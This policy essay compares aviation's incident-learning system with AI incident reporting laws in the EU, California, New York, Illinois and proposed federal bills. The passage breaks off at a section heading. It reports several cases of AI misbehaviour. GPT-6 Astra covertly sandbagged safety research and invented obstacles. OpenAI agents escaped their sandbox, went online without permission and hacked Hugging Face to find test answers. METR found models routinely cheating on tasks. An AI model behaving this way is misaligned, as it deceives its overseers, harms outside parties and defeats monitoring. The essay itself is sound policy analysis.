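# Can frontier AI incident reporting laws reproduce the way aviation learns from incidents?

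## How aviation learns from incidents, and which AI laws require reports

Incident reporting means telling a central body about accidents, failures and close calls so that others can learn from them. Civil aviation has done this systematically for half a century. Pilots, controllers and mechanics file reports, analysts look for patterns, independent investigators work out why the worst events happened, and regulators and airlines change their procedures. The European Union and California now require artificial intelligence developers to report certain serious events to a public authority, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. A legal duty to report covers only the filing, but most of what made reporting useful in aviation happens before or after a report is filed, as the case that led the United States to create its reporting system shows.

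### TWA flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 flew into the west slope of Mount Weather, Virginia, about 25 nautical miles from Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The flight had diverted to Dulles because crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington National. The investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft. According to the *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, the problem was that a controller told the crew they were "cleared for the approach" while they were still 44 nautical miles out, without giving them an altitude to hold.

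The captain took this to mean that he could go straight down to 1,800 feet, the altitude for the last part of the approach. The side view on his chart showed only that part. The plan view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a leg further out. The captain noticed this and discussed it with his crew, but decided that the clearance allowed him to go lower anyway. The controller expected the crew to fly the approach as charted. The controller's handbook classed the flight as a "nonradar arrival", which made the crew responsible for staying clear of the ground, but it did not define the term, and nobody told the crew that it applied to them.

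Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and survived. The NTSB did not name the airline, but NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), a history of the reporting system, does. In January 1974 United had started an internal programme that let its pilots report hazards anonymously, and had promised not to punish them. In October the crew used it to report that they had descended to 1,800 feet far too early on the way into Dulles, which they had noticed only when they reviewed the approach after landing. United showed the chart to several other pilots, who all read it correctly. It then warned its crews in a notice that a clearance for the approach generally left them to manage the descent themselves.

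A United representative contacted the Dulles tower of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and would watch such flights on radar when they had time. United therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA. The usual account is that the warning never left United. Slides from NASA (2021), for instance, say that the pilots told their company but that no mechanism existed for sharing the information with other airlines. That is right about the other airlines but leaves out United's contact with the FAA.

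The FAA had known about the ambiguity for years. TWA wrote to the agency in July 1970 that pilots and controllers might understand an approach clearance differently, and that the result could be disastrous. The US Air Force had raised the same problem. The FAA promised a study, sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December, and cancelled the notice the following June. FAA witnesses later testified that they had been unaware of any possible misunderstanding. The NTSB did not accept this, and listed the agency's failure to act in time among the factors that contributed to the crash.

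United had a good report but no way to get its lesson to other airlines' pilots, and reformers concentrated on that failure. The other failure was at the FAA, which had letters from an airline and an air force but no process for turning them into a lasting fix.

Witnesses also told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept unsafe conditions to themselves because they feared punishment, and asked for a system that would give reporters immunity. On 9 May 1975, before the Board published its final report in November, the FAA issued an advisory circular inviting pilots, controllers and anyone else who used the airspace to report deficiencies to it. But the FAA also enforces the rules that a reporter might have broken, so in August it agreed with NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, that NASA would collect and analyse the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened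 on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants reporters limited immunity, while NASA sets its policy and runs it.

ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first three months, according to its first quarterly report, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. In the same period, ASRS sent out 130 alert bulletins about possible hazards, and the FAA and others responded to 108 of them. By 1997, people, mostly pilots, were filing about 32,000 reports a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997).

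### The learning loop

A learning loop is a five-stage cycle in which somebody reports an event, others analyse and explain it, somebody makes a change, and somebody checks that it worked.

The first is the trigger, the event that somebody recognises as worth reporting, which need not be an accident. United's October descent was a near miss, meaning that it could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are valuable because they happen more often than crashes and the crew can explain afterwards what they were thinking.

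Next, someone who knows what happened has to write a report and send it beyond their own team. People do this more readily under what aviation calls a just culture, where they are punished for recklessness and deliberate violations but not for honest mistakes.

In the third stage, analysis, people who know the work read the report alongside similar ones, judge how urgent it is and look for patterns. At ASRS, they also de-identify it by removing anything that could reveal who filed it or whom it concerns.

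Some events then need an investigation to establish the cause. The investigators need access to the evidence and should preferably have no stake in the answer. For TWA 514, the NTSB used the flight recorders, the cockpit voice tape, the controllers' manuals and sworn testimony.

The last stage is feedback, in which the lesson reaches people who can act on it, they make a change, and someone checks the result. After the crash, the NTSB sent the FAA 14 recommendations. The FAA amended its rules to stress that pilots who are unsure what a clearance means must ask at once, and it took steps to add a warning to controllers' radar for aircraft that stray from their altitude.

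United's programme completed the first two stages and part of the third. It had no independent investigation, and only United's crews received its feedback. TWA's 1970 letter went straight to the regulator but led only to a notice that lasted about five months, so reaching the right office does not ensure that anyone learns from a report.

Different institutions handle different parts of learning from incidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations body, sets the standards under which its member states investigate accidents and run reporting systems. The FAA writes and enforces American rules and can order a fix. The NTSB finds causes and recommends changes, but cannot make or enforce rules. ASRS collects and analyses voluntary reports and sends out warnings.

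American aviation also separates compulsory reporting from voluntary reporting. Federal rules require an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB immediately of an accident and of certain listed incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, so that an investigation can start. Reporting to ASRS is voluntary. The FAA describes it as open to pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff who were involved in, or saw, a situation in which they believe somebody compromised safety. They decide what is worth reporting and don't need an employer's permission.

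*Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a paper from ASRS, argues that voluntary reports fill gaps left by accident investigations and compulsory notification, and that they give early warning of problems with new technology. ASRS is arguing for its own programme, but the Dulles case supports the argument. The United crew had caused no damage or injuries, and the FAA had no formal system for them to report a dangerous approach procedure. Others heard about it only because United had invited the crew to speak.

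### The AI reporting duties

The AI laws require companies to report incidents, so they are much closer to an operator's notice to the NTSB than to a pilot's report to ASRS.

The EU AI Act contains two duties to report "serious incidents", which it defines by the harm they lead to. Both duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and AI that acts as a safety component in regulated products. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice are the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this group. Providers of these models report mainly to the AI Office, the European Commission department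 that supervises general-purpose models.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer as a company that trains one. A "large" frontier developer also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which the laws define in four categories. Some of the laws' other duties depend on catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident of the kinds the laws list will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

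| Law | Who must report | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The national market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for systems that it alone supervises | 2 August 2026, though with little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
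| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Frontier developers | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws and adds compulsory outside audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers will report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, within 72 hours in most cases and 24 in some, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its obligations start only in 2028, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois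 Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes.

The European and American duties also differ in scope. Article 73 applies to systems that a provider has placed on the EU market, while the state duties apply to the company that trains the model, whether or not it has released it. This difference matters when a developer uses its own model internally, including before release. An aviation rule that covered only aircraft in airline service would similarly miss problems on test flights.

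### Whether the Digital Omnibus moved Article 73

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, and most summaries of it begin with the deadlines it postponed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), for example, reports that obligations for high-risk systems move from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A reader could easily conclude that incident reporting was postponed too.

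The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), did not formally postpone the incident reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act. It postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so it still applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, as the amended text of *Article 113* confirms. Digital Policy Alert, an independent tracker of digital legislation, also lists the duty as applicable since that day in its *European Union* entry on the Omnibus. The tracker treats the Omnibus as having brought the duty forward for AI in regulated products.

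In practice, the duty to report serious incidents probably does not bind providers yet. Article 73 has required providers of high-risk systems to report them since August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed Article 6, the provision in Section 1 of Chapter III that determines which systems count as high-risk. The transitional rule in Article 111 supports the same reading. Once the high-risk rules start, the Act will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after that date, apart from a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. No provision explicitly suspends Article 73, and a cautious provider might report anyway, but a provider that did not report in December 2026 could argue strongly that the duty did not yet apply.

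The system for receiving reports is also unfinished. The Act told the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, but the final version was still missing when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) appeared, after the Omnibus had passed. By then, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of their official contact points without reservation. Three more countries were waiting on a final national decision.

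The Omnibus changed who receives some of the reports. If one company or corporate group builds both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system that runs on it, the provider will in most cases report to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to the authority in the provider's home country. The same rule applies to high-risk AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still receive reports on products under EU safety law, critical infrastructure and a few other areas. For the big developers, this is probably the most useful part of the reform, because it lets one office see incidents involving both their models and the products they build on them.

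For frontier AI, though, the relevant European duty today is Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. The Commission issued a reporting template for it on 4 November 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As new models are released, this exemption covers a smaller share of the models in use.

### What the laws are meant to achieve

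To be fair, these laws should also be judged by their own stated aims. California's reasoning goes back to a report that a group of experts wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom in 2025. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious failure, so governments need a way to learn about harms that appear once people are using the models. The experts expected existing regulators to be able to deal with some of the risks that incident reports uncover, and expected a review of those regulators' powers to show where new authority was needed. This is close to the idea behind ASRS, that reports can provide knowledge nobody could have had in advance.

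The legislators who wrote SB 53 gave incident reports a narrower purpose. Their findings describe timely reporting as how public authorities learn of ongoing and emerging risks and get a chance to respond. Reports can serve that purpose well even if no other developer ever hears what happened, much as United's call to the Dulles tower would have succeeded if the controllers had changed what they did.

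The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice lists four aims for Article 73: to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust. The sponsor of the Illinois law, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, also spoke of transparency, accountability and public safety. Early detection and quick action fit the learning loop easily, but accountability is harder to fit. A company that expects a regulator to use its report against it has a reason to report late or to say as little as the law allows. Witnesses at the TWA 514 hearing described the same reluctance in pilots and controllers. Aviation addresses this by having NASA collect voluntary reports while the FAA handles enforcement. The AI laws mostly send a developer's report to an authority that also helps supervise or enforce the rules, and the main exception is Cal OES, an emergency agency.

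## Which events must be reported

Aviation's mandatory and voluntary reporting systems both cover events in which nobody was hurt, but most definitions in the AI laws apply only after someone has been harmed.

### Aviation's lists

eCFR's *Part 830* (1988), from the online edition of the US federal regulations, lists the events that an aircraft operator must report to the NTSB immediately. The list starts with accidents, meaning events between boarding and disembarking in which someone dies or suffers a serious injury, or in which the aircraft suffers substantial damage. It then adds twelve kinds of incident, most of which need not injure anyone. They include the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays and an airliner landing on a taxiway or the wrong runway.

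Some items depend on how much protection the aircraft had left. Operators must report a hydraulic failure on a large aircraft if the crew has to keep relying on the only remaining system to move the control surfaces, even if that system works. They must also report a collision avoidance alert if the pilots had to obey it to avert a substantial risk of collision.

For nearly all of these items, an operator can tell whether an event must be reported without knowing why it happened. The long list also adds little work for operators. They must file a written report within ten days of an accident, but after an incident they give only a short notice unless the NTSB asks for more. The NTSB cannot make safety rules for airlines, but it writes this notification rule and has amended the list of events four times since 1988.

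United's near miss on the way into Dulles in October 1974 would still not be on the list today. The aircraft had no failure and hit nothing, and no item on the list covers descending too early. A report like that reaches the authorities through ASRS. It accepts any safety concern except accidents and crimes, which other bodies investigate.

The European Union makes more of this reporting compulsory. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, controllers and certain other staff to report any event on an official list that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. The list includes near collisions with another aircraft, the ground or an obstacle, so the United crew would probably have had to report. They would have had 72 hours to do so after becoming aware of the event, and their airline would have had another 72 hours to inform the national authority. Events that are not on the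 list can be reported voluntarily.

### The four categories in California and New York

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm.

One category covers a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Developers must report unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or theft, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this category until it resulted in death or bodily injury. By then it might be impossible to trace the harm to the stolen copy.

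Another category is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The dangers that count towards this risk are expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and a model evading the control of its developer or user. The text of SB 53 on the legal database Counsel Stack also excludes some risks, including those from already public information and lawful federal government activity.

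The wording leaves some doubt about how much harm this category requires. A developer could argue that a catastrophic risk has not materialised until more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured, or the damage passes $1 billion. On a looser reading, a terrorist attack planned with a model's help would count even if it failed and injured only three people. The looser reading gives authorities more to learn from, but a company facing a fine would have good reason to argue for the stricter one.

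The third category is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The laws do not define loss of control. Under any definition, a model that copied itself to an outside server and ran there for a month would not fall into this category unless it killed or injured someone.

Only the deception category requires no harm, but an event has to meet five conditions at once:

- The model uses deceptive techniques.
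- It uses them against its developer.
- It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.
- The manner in which it happens demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The exclusion for evaluations is sensible because developers try to provoke deception in tests. Without it, they would have to report tests that worked as intended. The other conditions are harder to defend. Deceiving a customer or an outside evaluator would not count unless the model was also deceiving its developer. The catastrophic risk condition requires the developer to complete a risk assessment, or at least form a view on its result, before it knows whether it must report the event.

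### The harms in the EU AI Act

The EU sets a much lower threshold of harm. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
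- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough, and so is one unlawful rejection by a discriminatory hiring system if it breaches those obligations.

The word "indirectly" widens the definition further. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment, the system has contributed to the harm even though the doctor made the decision. The Commission's draft guidance gives a similar example.

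Article 73 of the EU AI Act narrows the reporting duty where other European laws already require equivalent reports. Under the Act, providers of high-risk AI in medical devices, and some other providers already subject to such laws, must report only breaches of fundamental rights. If a faulty diagnostic device injured a patient, for example, the manufacturer would report the injury under the medical device rules, not the AI Act.

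None of these outcomes is a near miss. The European definition requires less harm than the American ones, but it has no equivalent of the deception category, so a case in which a model deceived its developer would not count as a serious incident unless it led to one of the listed outcomes.

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 that providers can follow to show that they comply, does set deadlines in days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta refused. The chapter largely repeats the harms in Article 3(49) but adds serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, including the theft of its weights and cases where a model copies out its own weights.

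A signatory would thus have promised to report a serious theft of weights to the AI Office within five days, even if the theft injured nobody. California's weights category would not require a report of the same theft. The European code is closer to Part 830 on this point, because the theft itself is the reportable event, whether or not harm follows.

### When the clock starts

The reporting provisions of SB 53, also on Counsel Stack, give developers 15 days to report an incident. New York will give them 72 hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two deadlines also run from different starting points.

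| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the critical safety incident |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Both state laws, where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The developer discovers the danger |
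| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law | The provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident |
| EU Code of Practice | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |

The difference between "discovers" and "reasonably believes" matters most for deception. Suppose a developer sees suspicious behaviour on 1 March but doesn't establish until 22 March that the model was deceiving it. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 22 March and has until 6 April to report. In New York, the reporting period would start when the facts first supported a reasonable belief, which could be in the first few days of March.

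In Europe, the day limits set the latest time a provider may report. Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The count of days can start before the provider knows of the incident, for example when a hospital using the system learns of the harm first.

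The 24-hour rule in the state laws concerns imminent danger, but oddly, it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose a developer learned that thieves were about to use its stolen model in an attack. If the theft had not yet injured anyone, this rule would not require the developer to warn anyone. The developer would surely call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

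The short deadlines are easier to meet because none of these rules requires a complete account at the start. California and New York let a developer amend its report later, and Article 73 allows an incomplete first report.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reports that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI framed it as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

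OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. The company thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. But the model did not refuse openly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what it was doing. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

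An incident system should collect findings like this one. Other developers train their models with similar methods and also use them for safety research, so they have reason to check for the same problem.

Under California's law, only the deception category could apply, since nobody took the weights or was hurt. Inventing obstacles looks like a deceptive technique, and it deceived OpenAI. The evaluation exclusion probably covers the matched tasks, if OpenAI designed them to bring out the behaviour, but not what staff saw in ordinary work.

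It is much less clear that the model was subverting OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". Doing a research task badly is different from disabling a monitor, and the monitors' failure to detect it does not show that the model was trying to avoid them. The argument for subversion is stronger where the task was to build a safeguard. Even then, the event would be reportable only if OpenAI concluded that a gap of six percentage points demonstrated a materially increased risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

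California's law probably did not require a report. New York's and Illinois's laws probably would not require one either if a developer made such a finding after they take effect in January 2027. The main uncertainty is whether the behaviour meets the definition of catastrophic risk. A model that secretly does safety research badly becomes more dangerous as companies hand more of that research to models, so the same behaviour could eventually meet the definition.

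The EU AI Act is clearer and does not require a report. Article 73 does not apply, because a model doing research inside OpenAI is not a high-risk system on the European market. Article 55 covers OpenAI's most capable models, but poor research that has harmed nobody is not a serious incident and meets none of the Code's triggers.

The finding could still reach an authority in other ways. Signatories of the Code promise to update their safety report on a model if something materially undermines their case that its risks are acceptable. New York will require large frontier developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Both routes also depend on how the company judges the risk, and a periodic summary may arrive long after the event. In this case, everyone learned of the problem because OpenAI chose to publish it.

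Under a system like aviation's ASRS, by contrast, a researcher who saw the model invent an obstacle could have reported it the same day, without having to show that the behavior was deceptive or catastrophic.

### The case for narrow triggers

New York at first chose a broader definition. The original RAISE bill, in a version from the New York State Senate, covered "safety incidents" that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. These incidents included theft of model weights, critical failures of technical or administrative controls, unauthorised use, and a model autonomously doing something no user had requested.

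When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she wrote that it imposed broad obligations without enough detail, and the legislature agreed to change it. The amendments of March 2026 aligned the law with California's.

Her complaint had some substance. AI agents constantly take steps that no user requested, such as installing a missing program or deleting a temporary file. The increased-risk requirement would have excluded most such cases, but developers would have had to decide which ones. Fines now start at $1 million for a first failure to report and reach $3 million for later ones, so a cautious company might report everything that could conceivably qualify. A small state office could then miss a serious report among thousands of trivial ones.

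Compliance also takes time from the people who understand the incident and should be containing it during an emergency. A developer that operates in several states and in Europe may have to file several reports about one event. A narrow reporting duty, defined the same way in every state, reduces that work. It is also easier to enforce if both the company and the regulator can tell when it applies.

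The definition that replaced New York's is narrow, but its deception category is difficult to apply. Part 830 covers far more events, yet an operator can usually tell within minutes whether a listed event, such as an in-flight fire, has occurred, without having to assess accident risk. The trade-off between a broad duty and a clear one is therefore less severe than the New York debate suggests, at least for events that a developer can observe directly, such as unauthorised access to weights.

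### The case against

Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote their essay after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. They object that the laws require a developer to know, before reporting, what the report is supposed to help establish. Whether a model was really deceptive, or whether an incident points to greater danger, may become clear only after outsiders have asked questions. If developers must report only after those questions are answered, many of the cases in which they matter will go unreported.

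They also doubt the value of triggers that depend on severe harm. If an AI system contributes to dozens of deaths, the government will hear about it without a reporting law. A report could still explain the model's part in the disaster, which might not be obvious from outside, but such a trigger does little to prevent the first disaster.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. They would also require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They think such a broad duty is reasonable because the state laws require so little information in each report, and they would keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.

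The proposal would easily capture the Astra finding, since the behaviour was unexpected and the monitors mostly failed to catch it. But it takes judgement to decide whether an event would change somebody's understanding of the risks, and a company that prefers not to report could always say that it had expected the behaviour. Arnold and Llerena would address this by letting an agency refine the list by regulation as people learn more, as the NTSB does with Part 830.

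New York's regulator has fairly broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this with California, where the agency has no such general power. But the statute itself defines a critical safety incident. The regulator can probably explain what "deceptive techniques" means, and it might require more detail in reports, but dropping the injury requirement for stolen weights would probably take an amendment by the legislature.

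Voluntary reporting could make up for a narrow compulsory list, as it does in aviation. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold, but it does not encourage them to report less serious incidents involving frontier models. Both states will also accept reports from the public. However, these channels are for critical safety incidents, so they do not clearly cover an engineer's report of something worrying that meets none of the four definitions.

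### Defining a near miss for AI

If waiting for harm means reports come too late, laws could require reports of near misses instead. Aviation regulators can define near misses because they know how most accidents happen. Two aircraft should stay a certain distance apart, and a pilot or a computer can detect when they come closer. Engineers know how many hydraulic systems an aircraft has and how many have failed.

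AI developers have no agreed measure of how close an event came to catastrophe. If a model lies about having finished a task, one researcher might see a harmless quirk of training, while another might call it a near miss because the same behavior would be dangerous in a more capable model. Deciding what to report is even harder when such behavior is common. Arnold and Llerena cite an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, which found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. A duty to report every attempt would produce an enormous number of reports, most of them about an already known problem.

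The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a June bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, attempts a definition. It would require a report when three conditions are met: an incident of a listed kind was reasonably likely to occur, it would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and only something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. The bill's examples of what might prevent an incident in this way are the actions of a third party, a user who lacked the ability or intent to do harm, and other luck.

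Events in which only luck prevented harm are worth reporting, because the luck may not recur. But the bill's test excludes every case in which one of the developer's safeguards worked, even if four others had already failed. Part 830, by contrast, requires the operator to report an event when pilots need the collision avoidance system, itself a safeguard, to avoid a crash.

An AI rule could borrow that idea by requiring a report when all but one of the protections against a listed danger had failed. Developers could then decide whether to report based on what had happened, rather than guessing what might have happened. They would have to state their protections in advance, but large frontier developers already have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The rule would not settle which dangers to list.

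The bill's other triggers are also broad. A developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a model had tried to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards or resist shutdown. The bill exempts some behaviour that appears only in tests designed to provoke it. If the Commerce Department had designated GPT-6 Astra as a covered model, OpenAI would very probably have had to report that the model invented obstacles. Doing so deceives the people running the model, and staff had seen it in their own work.

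Some triggers concern what a model can do, even if nothing has happened. One is a capability that could materially speed up attacks on important software on a dangerous scale. The leading models of late 2026 might meet this trigger before release, in which case the government would receive a report on almost every new model as well as on incidents. The reports on new models may be useful, but they are closer to a certificate for a new aircraft type than to an incident report.

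### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It has the same four categories as the state laws, but it drops the requirement of death or injury for unauthorised access to weights and for loss of control. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to report to a law enforcement agency.

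This would fix the most obvious defect in how the state laws treat stolen weights. It might also produce some trivial reports, because the text sets no minimum level of seriousness. If an employee opened a file of weights without the right permission, that would apparently be a federally reportable incident, even if the file never left the company.

The effect on loss of control is harder to predict, since the bill does not define the term. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, reads it as covering any model that breaks out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which developers test it. The post supports that coverage and urges the sponsors to write it into the bill, because without a definition a developer could argue that it had lost control only if it could no longer stop the model. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of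 Rep. Trahan, lists "loss of control" without explaining it.

The post also warns that a duty to report every escape could have a bad side effect. Developers would want fewer escapes, and they could achieve this by training models not to try to escape or by accidentally training them to try only when nobody is watching. Since either would reduce the number of reports, a regulator would be wrong to treat a falling number as proof of safety. Aviation has a similar difficulty, because fewer reports can mean either fewer problems or less willingness to report them.

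The FRONTIER Act's deception category still requires the behaviour to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, so GPT-6 Astra would be about as hard to classify as it is in California. It would be a big stretch to say that OpenAI had lost control of a model that secretly does poor work, since the company could still retrain it or switch it off. The Act would cover more thefts and escapes than the state laws do, but probably not this kind of failure.

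The FRONTIER Act's triggers would also matter more than any single state's, because the bill would override state rules on incident reporting. Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Developers would have one definition and one deadline across the United States, but any gap in the federal definition would also apply nationwide.

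Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill. The House referred it to two committees on the day they introduced it, and it had gone no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

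## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the laws

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company uninvolved in the test. They were looking for the test's answers. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish on their own.

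California's reporting duty had been in force for six months when the intrusion happened. The intrusion is a good test of the law because nobody was hurt, and the law mostly covers incidents that cause injuries.

### Who learned what, and when

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. By then it knew that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model the agent ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI named its own models on 21 July. Its technical report, released on 26 August, dates the break-in to 11–13 July and gives a much longer history.

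| Date (2026) | Who learned something | What they learned | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Agents were leaving each other messages and getting online without permission | The team saw it happen |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security staff | Agents in a hacking test were probing the company's research network | An automated alert |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff | Agents had taken over an internal service | An alert after the service failed |
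| 16 July | The public | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's announcement |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Something unusual was happening on the research network | An automated alert |
| 20 July | Both companies | They were investigating the same event | They compared evidence |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI's announcement |
| 28 July | The public | The agents had also used four accounts on other services | OpenAI's update |
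| 26 August | The public | The full chronology, including the warnings since May | OpenAI's technical report |

The two companies connected the agents to the break-in without help from a regulator. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in.

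Governments learned of the intrusion through ordinary channels. The blogger thezvi writes in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that Hugging Face had reported the hack to the authorities by the time OpenAI came forward. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

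A report would have been most useful before 11 July. When staff traced the June alert to agents in a hacking test, the on-call team advised that the test could continue. After the July alert, OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders handling the July response did not understand the messages between agents, although another team had seen some of them in May. The FAA had also failed to act on the warnings it had before the TWA 514 crash.

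These early events were near misses, and no AI law clearly required OpenAI to report them. If California's law had covered the June event and its 15-day deadline had run from the alert, the report would have been due on 12 July, during the break-in. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 30 June.

### Applying California's definition

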